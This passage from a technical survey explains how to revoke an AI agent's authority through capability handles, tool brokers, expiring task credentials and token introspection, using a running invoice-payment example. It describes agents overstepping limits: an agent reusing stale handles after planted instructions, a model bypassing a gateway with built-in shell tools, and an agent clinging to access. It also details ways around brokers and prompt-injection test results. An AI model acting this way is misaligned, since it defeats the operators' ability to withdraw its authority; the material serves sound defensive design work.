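A *handle* is an opaque reference to a record that PORTICO keeps. The record ties the handle to one task, one resource, one kind of effect and one *epoch*, a counter that a revocation advances. PORTICO rejects a handle from an old epoch even if the agent has since received a new grant for the same resource. This solves Redell's problem with reused slots. Suppose the finance manager stopped payments at 14:00 and restored them at 14:20. The agent would need a new handle, and any copy that the sub-agent kept from 13:57 would stay invalid. With the simple caretaker,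 restoring `target` would make every old copy work again.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the process with a task in which the agent must carry an optional timeout setting from one file, `api.py`, into another, `serialization.py`.

| Step | What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Offers the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test |
| 2 | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
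| 3 | Requests access to the serialization file | Grants the request and issues handles for the next turn |
| 4 | Reads and edits the file with the handles | Allows both calls |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| 6 | Presents an old serialization handle | Refuses, because the handle is out of date |
| 7 | Tries the packaging notes again | Refuses, as before |

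The file's name remains in the model's context after step 5, so the model can still generate a request to edit the file. A list of permissions fixed for the whole task would have allowed the edit at step 6.

To measure what closure adds, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same turns but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task and stayed within its scope in all 10 runs. When the agent tried to reread a resource after closure, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the other version permitted it in all 10. In a separate audit, a script replayed an old handle to write to a file in six cases. PORTICO carried out none of the writes, and the other version carried out all six. The counts were the same when a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse its handle.

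Correct code would produce these results by design, and Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted audit as a check that the system follows its protocol. The results don't show how often agents would try to reuse old authority.

PORTICO also hides options that the agent cannot currently use. Santos-Grueiro tested this by showing the agent a broader set of options under the same rules. No forbidden effect occurred with either set in 20 runs, but PORTICO blocked 84 proposals with the broad set and 67 with the narrow one. In a second check, on eight other episodes, it blocked 39 with the broad set and 48 with the narrow one. It is therefore unclear whether hiding options reduces forbidden requests. The check on each call stopped the forbidden effects in both versions.

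Withdrawing authority also kept agents from finishing some legitimate work. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 of 185 under a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. In supplementary tests on real Python projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, but in all 42 when the grants never ended. Santos-Grueiro attributes the second gap to contracts that closed grants too early or gave no way to renew them, and to models that did not request a new grant. The invoice agent could fail in the same way if its authority to pay ended after each batch and nobody had written a rule for late invoices.

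The experiments are small, and most used repositories that Santos-Grueiro set up for them. The main results come from a single model. PORTICO's guarantees depend on the contract. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately wrote a rule granting access to the packaging notes, PORTICO followed it and the violation occurred.

The test system also handled one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro warns that a system with concurrent requests must either put revocations and effects into a single order or check the handle again immediately before the effect. Otherwise a revocation prevents only new approvals, and a call that PORTICO has already permitted can still go ahead. The payment at C has likewise already been permitted, so switching off a caretaker or advancing an epoch will not stop it unless something checks again before it commits (see "Races between a revocation and an action").

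## Tool brokers

A tool broker is a caretaker for ordinary credentials. It holds the real credential, and the agent never sees it. Many agents still run without a broker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, project settings files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls the credentials agents usually get "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets".

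To add a broker, the company would register a credential for it at the payment service and have the service reject tokens from agents, including token A. The agent would get a handle that works only at the broker.

### One payment, step by step

At 13:59:40 the agent sends its handle to the broker with a request to pay a supplier $1,400. The broker then takes seven steps:

1. It authenticates the agent, without relying on what the request claims. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection. An agent on another machine can present a short-lived certificate that identifies its program. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that HashiCorp Vault, a store for secrets, now accepts one kind.
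2. It looks up the grant. The handle leads to a record that allows this agent to pay invoices of up to $2,000. The broker checks that the record still exists, has not expired and carries the current epoch.
3. It compares the tool, the arguments and the amount with the grant. The tool must be the payment tool, the recipient must be an approved supplier, and the amount must be within the limit.
4. It attaches the real credential. CapSeal's broker rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies, so the agent cannot slip in another credential.
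5. It forwards the request to the payment service.
6. It filters the reply. Jin and colleagues remove credentials from it, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on company servers, also limits its size and strips markup that attackers use to hide instructions.
7. It logs the request, the decision and the result.

When the finance manager withdraws the agent's authority at 14:00:00, the broker marks one record as revoked. The agent's request at 14:00:20 fails at the second step, as does any request the sub-agent at B makes with a copy of the handle. The company doesn't have to find the copies or change anything at the payment service, and payroll can continue under its own grant. A payment that has already passed the second step may still go through, which is the problem at C.

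Jin and colleagues tested whether their broker kept credentials secret. In trials with prompts designed to extract a web service's key, two systems that gave the key directly to the agent leaked it every time, while the system with the broker never did. The tests provide little evidence about how well the scope checks work, because no system made an unauthorised call, even without a broker. Jin and colleagues did not measure how quickly a revocation takes effect.

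### Checks on arguments

A list of permitted tools is not enough for the third step, because a harmful call can use the same tool as a harmless one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a tool that changes how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero takes the program offline. Similarly, the invoice agent's payment tool could be used to pay a supplier or a thief.

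Common frameworks for building agents leave the developer to check whether a call is authorised, given the values in it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that none made this check by default. In a test with a mock payment system, a framework carried out an unauthorised payout, and an added gate refused the identical call.

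The gate also refused a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic. Comparing this value with any limit gives "false", so a rule that refuses amounts greater than $2,000 would let it through. A broker should therefore check that each argument is of the right kind before applying the limit.

### Making the call or lending a credential

The broker described above calls the payment service itself. A broker could instead give the agent a short-lived substitute credential and let the agent call the service. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares these designs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document valid for at most six months, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF's page lists it as an individual submission that is not assigned to any publication stream, and it expired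 on 30 September 2026.

| | The broker makes the call | The agent gets a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A handle or session token that works only at the broker | A temporary credential that the service accepts |
| Who checks the arguments | The broker, on every call | The service, as far as its credentials can express limits |
| When a revocation takes effect | At the next call | When the credential expires, unless the service learns of the revocation sooner |
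| What the service must support | Nothing new | Short-lived credentials |
| Main cost | An extra network hop on every call | A trip to the broker for each new credential |

Hartman recommends the substitute wherever the service supports it, because calls don't have to queue at the broker and the large cloud providers already issue such credentials. These advantages matter little for the invoice agent, whose three payments a minute will not overload a broker. A substitute can also remain valid after the revocation. If the agent obtained a 60-second token just before 14:00:00, it could keep making payments for another minute, perhaps faster than usual, and the calls would not pass through the broker. Hartman acknowledges that there will always be some delay before a revocation takes effect at services that cache their authorisation decisions.

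A substitute can also lose limits that were in the original grant. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still lets the agent write to Bob. If *P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) the effects these allow, Zhou and Zhang require

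α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧,

where α translates the effects into the policy's terms and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. If the payment service's tokens can express "may pay" but not "up to $2,000, to approved suppliers", a substitute breaks this condition. A broker that makes the call can apply the missing limits itself.

Some older services offer only long-lived keys. For these, Hartman describes a last resort in which the broker gives the agent the real key and schedules its revocation. He advises against this for new systems, because a failed revocation leaves the key working indefinitely.

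Work on both designs continues. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a later Internet-Draft that expires in January 2027, also keeps the underlying OAuth tokens from agents and adds revocation that cascades in real time. The open-source project agentgateway (2026) has taken up Hartman's idea of attaching the credential to a request on its way to the service, which it calls "much easier to describe than to build".

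### The broker in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi first checked existing software against eight requirements, including revocation that reaches enforcement points promptly and decisions made outside the model. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation rules. The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default, and MCP partly met some.

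They also compared nine standards with the same list, and none covered every item. They rated none of the nine as providing full revocation. These ratings rest on their own readings of the specifications, which they invite others to check. Their tables disagree about MCP's support for revocation, which is partial in one and absent in the other.

Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. On each call it checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, whether the right program is presenting it, and whether the call is within its limits. The broker stopped all four attacks that had succeeded when the model made the decisions. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove a limit from a token and to use a token derived from a revoked one.

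The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because guessing a valid signature is practically impossible. The test mainly checks for mistakes in how the broker reads tokens.

The paper measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 generated delegation scenarios, set in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a shared bearer token, the sub-agent could take all 8,100. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average. The ratio depends on the size of the artificial environment, as the paper notes, so it matters more that the broker allowed exactly the actions in the sub-agent's task. The test used no live model, its code is unreleased, and the broker handled abstract pairs of tools and resources. A real broker would also have to translate each request into such a pair correctly.

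### AgentCap

*AgentCap* issues a separate signed token for each tool call the agent proposes. The agent presents the token to a gateway, which makes the call if the token is valid. The token is a substitute credential that the service itself doesn't accept, so the gateway can still refuse it after a revocation.

Each token specifies an agent, a session, an action, a resource and a declared purpose. It also has an expiry time and a *call budget*, the number of times the agent may use it. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the recipient must be supported by a source that the policy treats as trusted, such as the user's instructions. An account number that appears only in an untrusted document does not qualify.

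Before forwarding a call, the gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining budget, and the identity of the agent presenting it. It also checks that the request matches the token's action and resource. If a revocation hasn't yet reached the gateway, as at E, the token's short life and small budget limit the harm, because each token the agent holds could make at most one payment, within 30 seconds of issue.

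The AgentCap paper tests the system on two collections of tasks in which planted text is meant to redirect an agent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases, some in banking, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The policies were based on the tools and the user tasks, and were frozen before the tests. The table shows percentages without and with AgentCap.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
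|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0 | 73.0 → 65.4 |

Without any attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks only needed the model to make a false statement, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used arguments that the policy left unprotected or values from fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The table reports one run per condition, so it does not show how much the results would vary. The benchmarks test planted instructions, so a low attack rate does not show how quickly a revocation takes effect.

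AgentCap can revoke authority automatically. It keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after every refusal or abnormal result. After three in a row, it revokes all the agent's tokens. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for sending money, so under the default settings a single refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, would stop new payments. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so the invoice agent would need 79 of them before it could pay again, even if the refusal was a mistake.

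### Paths around the broker

Brokers depend on complete mediation, meaning that every sensitive action must go through them. *aiAuthZ* reports that this failed in tests with two programs for running agents. When the programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The aiAuthZ gateway also returns only a verdict by default, so the program running the agent has to enforce it. In an optional mode, the gateway attaches the credential and makes the call itself.

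**Keys in the environment.** The audit in *Caging the Agents* shows how easily keys end up where agents can read them. Deleting the file that contains a key is not enough, because the agent may have copied the key. The company has to disable the key at the payment service and give the broker a new one. Hartman adds that the agent should have no network connection to the store of secrets, no permission to read from it and no access to its files. A network rule can stop the agent from using a leftover key from its own machine, but it can't stop someone from using a copy elsewhere.

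**Open network access.** An agent that can connect to any address can try every credential it finds, and some tools require none. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study by H. Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication. Removing credentials doesn't protect such a server, but a firewall can if it lets the agent connect only to the broker and lets the server accept connections only from the broker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* limits agents to a list of permitted domain names. Hartman also suggests making the service's name resolve to the broker's address, although an agent that knows the service's IP address could bypass this. An agent may also be able to tunnel through a permitted address.

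Suppose the company's accounting software has its own connection to the payment service, and the agent can use that software. After 14:00 the agent asks it to pay an invoice. A rule that blocks traffic from the agent to the payment service has no effect, because the request comes from the accounting software. The company can remove the software's payment credential and route its payments through the broker, or block the agent from using the software. Hartman recommends comparing the payment service's logs with the broker's to find forgotten connections, since a payment that appears only in the service's logs bypassed the broker.

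A shell tool runs any command the agent writes, including one that contacts the payment service, so permission to use the shell does not limit what the agent can do with it. The company can run the shell in an isolated environment that contains no credentials and can connect only to the broker. A payment command must then pass the usual checks or fail. Jin and colleagues restrict the tool itself. Their broker runs only commands that match an approved template, with a limited number of arguments, on a server whose cryptographic key it has verified. An isolated shell can still leave a script in a shared folder, where another program might run it with that program's credentials, so the company should isolate the files as well.

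Hartman concedes that network rules may be impractical on shared development machines that do not isolate programs from one another. A company that runs the invoice agent on such a machine cannot honestly state a bound *W* for its payments, even if the broker immediately refuses every call.

### Objections to brokers

A broker puts many credentials in one place. Hartman points to LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that holds companies' keys for AI services. In March 2026 attackers added a credential-stealing program to its published packages. He cites an estimate that they took more than 300 GB of compressed data affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. But the program also collected keys and settings files from any machine that ran the packages, so the incident also shows the risk of scattering keys across machines.

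Hartman proposes splitting the broker in two. One part decides on requests but cannot read credentials, and the other handles credentials but acts only on signed decisions. An attacker who takes over the deciding part can still approve payments but cannot steal the payment key. The part that handles credentials is still exposed while it uses them. A broker that makes the calls also sees their contents. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) raises this problem for gateways between agents and model providers, and proposes running the gateways inside protected hardware whose software others can verify. Jin and colleagues describe the same protection for their broker, but their prototype does not include it.

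The added delay is small in the published measurements. Dantuluri and Sundi report about 2.6 microseconds per decision, and AgentCap takes about 80 microseconds to verify a token. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a typical web request took 0.31 milliseconds through the broker and 0.16 without it. All three tests ran on local machines, so these figures leave out the travel time to a broker elsewhere on the network. The delay would be negligible for an agent that pays every 20 seconds. Human approval takes far longer, and Hartman's default is to wait five minutes for an answer before refusing.

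A broker can also break down. Hartman would have it refuse calls whenever the policy, the credentials or the audit log is unavailable, so that an outage stops payments but never undoes a revocation. Because staff who need to pay suppliers will look for a way around the broker, Hartman allows emergency access that two people must approve and that ends after 30 minutes by default. Emergency access opened for the invoice agent at 13:50 could last until 14:20, so a revocation has to close it as well. Running several brokers makes an outage less likely, but a revocation must then reach all of them. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a working system with several gateways.

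Finally, the broker pays with its own credential at the request of others, so it can be tricked into misusing that credential, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Checking each request against the caller's own grant prevents the simplest abuse, in which an agent with no right to pay asks the broker to do it. Requests that fit the grant but not the user's wishes are harder to stop. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested 50 attacks in which a value came from a trusted source but the user had not authorised its use. Checking only the source stopped none of them, but also comparing the value with a record of what the user wanted stopped all 50. A different strict check also stopped all 50 but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

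This weakness can let payments continue after a revocation, as with the month-end program. At 14:05 the invoice agent might ask a purchasing agent, whose grant has not been revoked, to pay a supplier. The broker then receives a valid request from an authorised caller. AgentCap's check on recipients would stop the payment if the account number came only from the invoice agent's message and the policy treated such messages as untrusted. But the payment would go through if the purchasing agent found the same number in a trusted list of suppliers.

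## Credentials that expire

A credential *expires* when it reaches an end time that its issuer fixed in advance. The authorization server issues token A at 13:57 with an expiry time of 14:07, and the payment service checks that time against its own clock on each request. Nobody has to send the service a message, so expiry still works if the network fails or the finance manager never notices a problem. By contrast, to revoke a token, someone has to decide to end it after it was issued, and that decision has to reach whatever checks the token. However, nobody can bring the expiry time forward, so when the finance manager wants to end token A at 14:00, expiry alone leaves it valid for another seven minutes.

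### From leases to task credentials

Expiring credentials have a precedent in file systems. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, wanted workstations to keep local copies of files without using outdated ones. They defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a program file can run its own copy for ten seconds without contacting the file server. Before installing a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If a workstation doesn't respond, perhaps because its connection has failed, the server waits for that lease to expire before installing the new version.

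The length of the lease determines how often the workstation must contact the server. The workstation checks before every use if the length is zero, and never checks if the lease is infinite, depending instead on the server to report changes. Gray and Cheriton write that the Andrew file system tried both. In the prototype, the checks overloaded the server as the system grew. In the later version, the server sent notices instead. A workstation that lost its connection could then go on using outdated files, though a check every ten minutes limited the damage. For their own system, V, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level with a zero lease, leaving total server traffic only 4.5% higher than with infinite leases.

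A ten-minute token is a lease on the right to make payments, but its holder may not be honest. The workstations in the 1989 design checked their own leases and stopped using them slightly early to allow for clock differences. An invoice agent trying to keep its access would not stop early, so the payment service must check whether the token has expired.

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest applied similar reasoning to certificates, which are signed statements such as "this key belongs to an employee". Issuers commonly published periodic lists of revoked certificates, and anyone relying on a certificate had to fetch the latest list. Rivest argued that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence that it is still valid must be, because they bear the risk of a wrong decision. A badge reader for a sensitive room may need evidence less than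 a day old, which a weekly list can't provide. The simplest recent evidence is a newly issued certificate. An employee fired yesterday couldn't get one, so the door would stay shut even without a revocation list.

Under the strictest version of this scheme, a certificate is "good until the expiration date. Period." Rivest acknowledged that an issuer might set that date too late, and proposed a compromise with two dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the earlier date. Between the two dates, it is probably still good, but a careful recipient can demand a newer one. If token A were guaranteed until 13:58 and expired at 14:07, the payment service could accept it at 14:00:20 for a $30 invoice but demand a new token for a $1,400 invoice.

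Rivest treated stolen keys separately. He proposed bureaus that would collect reports of lost or stolen keys over a fast, reliable network and certify, on request, that they had received no such report about a given key. So even this scheme depends on messages to handle theft. McDaniel and Rubin (2001) took up his arguments in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”* and wrote that the use of revocation lists had long been debated.

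For agents, the same idea leads to *task credentials*, which an issuer creates for one task and which expire soon after the task should be done. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's cloud platform that exchanges an access token for a narrower one, which is meant for a single service and identifies both the user and the agent. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give the example of an agent that uses several helpers to plan a holiday. During the planning, each helper has a token that lets it hold seats or rooms but not pay for them. Once the traveller approves the plan, the planning agent revokes these tokens and issues new ones for spending more precise amounts.

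### What token A exposes

The residual window of an expiring token is its remaining lifetime plus any clock error, or τ − *r* + ε, where τ is the token's lifetime, *r* is its age when the principal revokes, and ε is how far the payment service's clock runs slow. For token A in the original example, the window is seven minutes, long enough for 21 payments worth up to $42,000. If revocations fall at random moments in a token's life, the window averages τ/2, ignoring clock error. For ten-minute tokens, that is five minutes, or 15 payments worth up to $30,000.

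The finance manager cannot use the average as the bound *W*, because a revocation may come just after the agent gets a new token. The bound has to be τ + 2ε, the limit given in "What the design must withstand". For ten-minute tokens and accurate clocks, that allows 30 payments worth up to $60,000. The company can remove the clock error from the bound by having the payment service refuse tokens 2ε before they expire.

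The average also assumes that the agent replaces each token only when it expires. If the agent renews two minutes early, its token always has between two and ten minutes left, which raises the average to six. If it renews at every opportunity, its token always has nearly the full ten minutes left.

### The price of shorter lifetimes

Shorter lifetimes reduce the exposure but require more renewals. If *N* agents each renew once per lifetime of τ seconds, the issuer handles *N*/τ renewals per second. The table compares the invoice agent's exposure with the load from 10,000 agents.

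| Lifetime | Largest loss after a revocation | Average loss | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $360,000 | $180,000 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | $60,000 | $30,000 | 17 |
| 5 minutes | $30,000 | $15,000 | 33 |
| 1 minute | $6,000 | $3,000 | 167 |
| 20 seconds | $2,000 | $1,000 | 500 |

If tokens expire after 20 seconds, each agent needs a new one for every payment. The issuer then handles as many requests as it would if the payment service checked each payment with it.

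These renewal rates are averages, but renewals can bunch together. If all 10,000 agents started at nine o'clock with ten-minute tokens, the issuer would get 10,000 requests at once every ten minutes. Microsoft's identity service varies its token lifetimes to avoid such spikes (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts*, 2023).

A lifetime can also be too short to be useful. Gray and Cheriton calculate a lease's useful term by subtracting its delivery time and an allowance for clock error from its full term. If no time is left, the holder gains nothing, but others must still wait for the lease to end, so Gray and Cheriton recommend a term of zero over a very short one.

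### The right to renew

A ten-minute limit on a token does little to restrict the agent if it can keep getting new ones. The lasting authority is then the right to renew, which in OAuth is usually a refresh token. AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token* gives typical lifetimes of one or two hours for access tokens and about 30 days for refresh tokens. AWS's AgentCore service stores both for agents and uses the refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The invoice agent, at its usual pace, would make 129,600 payments in 30 days.

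The company therefore has to stop renewal before it cancels the access token. Suppose it cancels token A at 14:00:00 and the refresh token ten seconds later. At 14:00:05 the agent can get a new access token that lasts until 14:10:05, three minutes after token A would have expired. If the issuer takes time *d* to stop renewing, the bound becomes *W* = *d* + τ + 2ε.

The agent may not hold the right to renew. Microsoft says that an agent identity in its Entra service has no credentials of its own, and that a separate object called a blueprint obtains tokens on its behalf. If the company's invoice agent uses Entra, the company has to stop the blueprint from obtaining tokens for that agent. A service that stores tokens may also have outdated information about them. AWS warns that AgentCore cannot detect when a customer revokes a token at the provider that issued it. The company should therefore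 check with the provider to find out whether renewal has stopped.

With *heartbeat renewal*, a credential expires unless a controller on the principal's side keeps sending a regular signal, each of which extends it for a short time. The finance manager revokes the agent's authority by stopping the signal. If the controller sends a signal every 20 seconds and each one keeps the credential valid for 70 seconds, two signals in a row can get lost without interrupting the agent. If the last signal goes out at 14:00:00, the agent can still make the payments due at 14:00:20, 14:00:40 and 14:01:00, worth up to $6,000.

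Gray and Cheriton described a similar arrangement for widely shared files. Their server would regularly extend the leases on these files by broadcast. To change a file, the server would leave it out of the broadcast and wait for its lease to expire. For agents, the signal has to come from the principal's side, because an agent that controlled its own signal could keep sending it. The disadvantage is that if a controller crashes, every agent that depends on it stops.

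Zhu and Wang accept expiry and heartbeats as ways to limit how long a credential lasts after its controller is gone, but point out that the effects of using it can remain. Before a token expires, its holder may have used it to create another token, start a lasting job such as the queued payments at D, or authorise a preparation step whose final commit no longer checks the token.

### Tasks that outlast their credentials

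Some tasks take longer than a token lasts. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a reader's script that fetched data from Microsoft and failed with an "unauthorized" error after about an hour because its token had expired. Agents can run much longer. AWS allows AgentCore sessions of up to eight hours, and South describes an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over days or weeks.

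Suppose the invoice agent starts a batch of 40 invoices with a new ten-minute token that it cannot renew. It pays 30 invoices before the token expires, and the payment service refuses the rest. The company can pay the other ten later if it has a record of which payments went through. Without one, an agent that restarts the batch may pay some suppliers twice. Stopping midway can itself do harm, for example if an agent has closed an old account but not yet opened its replacement.

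South proposes giving such agents a lasting identity, separate from the user's session, so they can authenticate over long periods. If a step needs further approval, the agent can request it through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a protocol that sends the request to the approver's own device. The agent can continue with other work while it waits.

Tokens can still be short-lived, but an agent whose identity outlasts them can obtain new ones. Each renewal should therefore check both the agent's identity and whether the principal still authorises the task.

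### Credentials with a limited number of uses

An expiry time limits how long an agent can keep making payments, but not how much it can pay in that time. With seven minutes left, the invoice agent could make 21 payments at its usual pace, or hundreds if it ran faster without a rate limit. South considers time limits alone unsuited to fast agents and proposes also limiting the number of uses, as AgentCap does with its call budget. If the agent had a token with five uses left at 14:00, it could pay at most $10,000, however fast it ran. Copying the token would not raise that limit if all the copies shared one count of uses.

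The payment service can check a signature and an expiry time *offline* (without contacting another system). A limit on the number of uses can be checked offline only if one component handles every use. If the company's two gateways each kept their own count, a five-use token would allow ten payments worth up to $20,000. The gateways need a shared counter that they update before each payment, and a gateway that loses contact with it must stop processing these payments. The company could avoid the shared counter by tying each token to one gateway, but the agent then couldn't use the token if that gateway failed.

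Limiting how many times a token can be used also adds renewals. The invoice agent would use up five payments in 100 seconds, so 10,000 such agents would need 100 renewals a second. If renewal continued after 14:00, the agent would get another five uses with each renewal. The token also needs an expiry time, because otherwise a thief could keep it and make the unused payments months later.

### Asking the issuer at every use

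The payment service could instead send the token to the issuer on every request to check whether it is still active. RFC 7662 standardizes this check for OAuth as *token introspection*. Once the issuer has recorded a revocation, the agent's next request fails.

Subramanian and Sengupta favour a service that can confirm whether a token is still valid. They write that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if recipients check tokens entirely offline. Because network access is widespread, they consider the delay from contacting the service acceptable in most cases. Rivest wanted the holder of a certificate to supply recent evidence that it is still valid, partly because a busy server then doesn't have to fetch that evidence itself. He reserved online checks for recipients that need absolute certainty.

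The choice matters most during a *network partition*, a failure that leaves systems running but unable to reach one another. Suppose the payment service loses contact with the issuer at 13:59. With introspection, it cannot confirm any token, so it rejects them all, and the agent makes no payments after 14:00. With ten-minute tokens checked offline, the agent can go on paying until 14:07. The best argument for introspection is that the service never pays on authority it cannot confirm.

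But introspection would also stop payroll and every other legitimate payment until the connection returned. An attacker who could cut the connection could therefore stop these payments. The company's staff might respond by letting the service accept tokens it cannot confirm, and a revoked token would then work until it expired or the connection returned. Short lifetimes avoid this choice because the service can check an expiry time without the connection. Payments continue through a brief failure, and the bound *W* does not change.

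It also matters which connection fails. If the agent can still reach the issuer but the payment service can't, offline checks let legitimate agents keep working through an outage of any length, while the issuer refuses to renew revoked tokens. If the finance manager can't reach the issuer, neither method helps, because the issuer keeps renewing the agent's tokens and confirming that they are active. Requiring a heartbeat from the manager's side would stop the agent in this case, because the heartbeat would not arrive.

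A service can also combine the two methods by reusing each answer from the issuer for a minute. This reduces queries, but a revoked token may keep working for up to a minute, as a one-minute token would. For the invoice agent, asking every time seems better because one query every 20 seconds is a small load, a payment may be worth $2,000, and most suppliers can wait through a short outage. Short lifetimes suit a tool that makes thousands of low-risk requests a minute. The issuer could also notify the service when it revokes a token, as "Delivering a revocation to every enforcement point" describes.

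### Lifetimes on current platforms

The lifetimes in vendors' documentation are mostly much longer than ten minutes. Microsoft gives each Entra access token a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes and lets administrators choose a lifetime between ten minutes and one day. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* gives a default of 60 minutes. These defaults apply to applications in general. Okta mentions agents only to set a minimum lifetime of five minutes for their tokens. AgentCore relies on the lifetimes that outside providers set.

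| Platform | Lifetime | Payments the invoice agent could make | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | 60–90 minutes by default | 270 | $540,000 |
| PingOne | 60 minutes by default | 180 | $360,000 |
| AWS AgentCore | Often 1–2 hours | 360 | $720,000 |
| Okta for AI Agents | At least 5 minutes | 15 at the minimum | $30,000 |

A company that uses Okta cannot rely on expiry alone to end access within one minute, although Okta says it plans to allow shorter token lifetimes for agents. Microsoft describes token lifetime as a trade-off between performance and how long a client keeps access after someone disables the user's account. It extends token lifetimes to between 24 and 28 hours when both the client and the service support a system that quickly reports such changes.

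A token's default lifetime can also exceed the agent's. Microsoft notes that an agent may exist for only a few minutes, so a token with the average default lifetime of 75 minutes could outlast it by more than an hour. Microsoft also says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to end access after someone deletes a user's account, because it waits for the existing token to expire.

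## Delivering a revocation to every enforcement point

At 14:00:00 the finance manager revokes the invoice agent's authority, and the authorization server records the change. One of the company's two gateways receives the revocation within a second and refuses the agent's next payment. The gateway at E doesn't receive it, so it accepts token A and forwards the payment. The gateway at E is working correctly, but a self-contained token doesn't reflect changes to the issuer's record. A gateway that reuses the issuer's earlier responses can also have outdated information.

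Someone has to send the revocation to any gateway that doesn't check with the issuer on every request. Delivery matters most for long-lived tokens, such as the 28-hour tokens Microsoft issues where its change-reporting system is in use. If the invoice agent had such a token and the revocation never reached the payment service, the agent could make 5,040 payments, worth up to $10.1 million.

### What the standards promise

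*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a web address on the authorization server where a client can send a token it no longer needs. The design was meant for logouts and uninstalled applications, and it suits them better than an agent that won't stop. Only the client that received the token can make the request, and it must include its credentials. In the invoice example, the client is the agent's own program. The finance manager therefore needs control of that program's credentials or some other way to revoke, which the standard allows but does not define.

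OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation (RFC 7009) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server returns status code 200 both when it revokes a token and when the token was already invalid, so a script that sends the wrong string would also appear to succeed. Under the standard, invalidation is immediate, although in practice it may reach some servers before others. The standard recommends minimising this delay but sets no limit on it. For self-contained tokens, it leaves immediate revocation to communication between the authorization server and the service, for which there was no standard in 2013.

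*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an outside party, such as a security tool, to ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. Revoking access tokens is optional, because a server that doesn't store them may be unable to revoke them. The success code, 204, means only that revocation has begun. The server may also send a notice when it has finished, but the notice covers only its own tokens and the new login requirement, not whether gateways have acted on the revocation.

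A request under this proposal identifies a user, so if the invoice agent works under the finance manager's account, revoking its tokens this way also logs the manager out. The proposal also has no formal standing at the IETF, which lists Parecki's draft as expired since August 2026.

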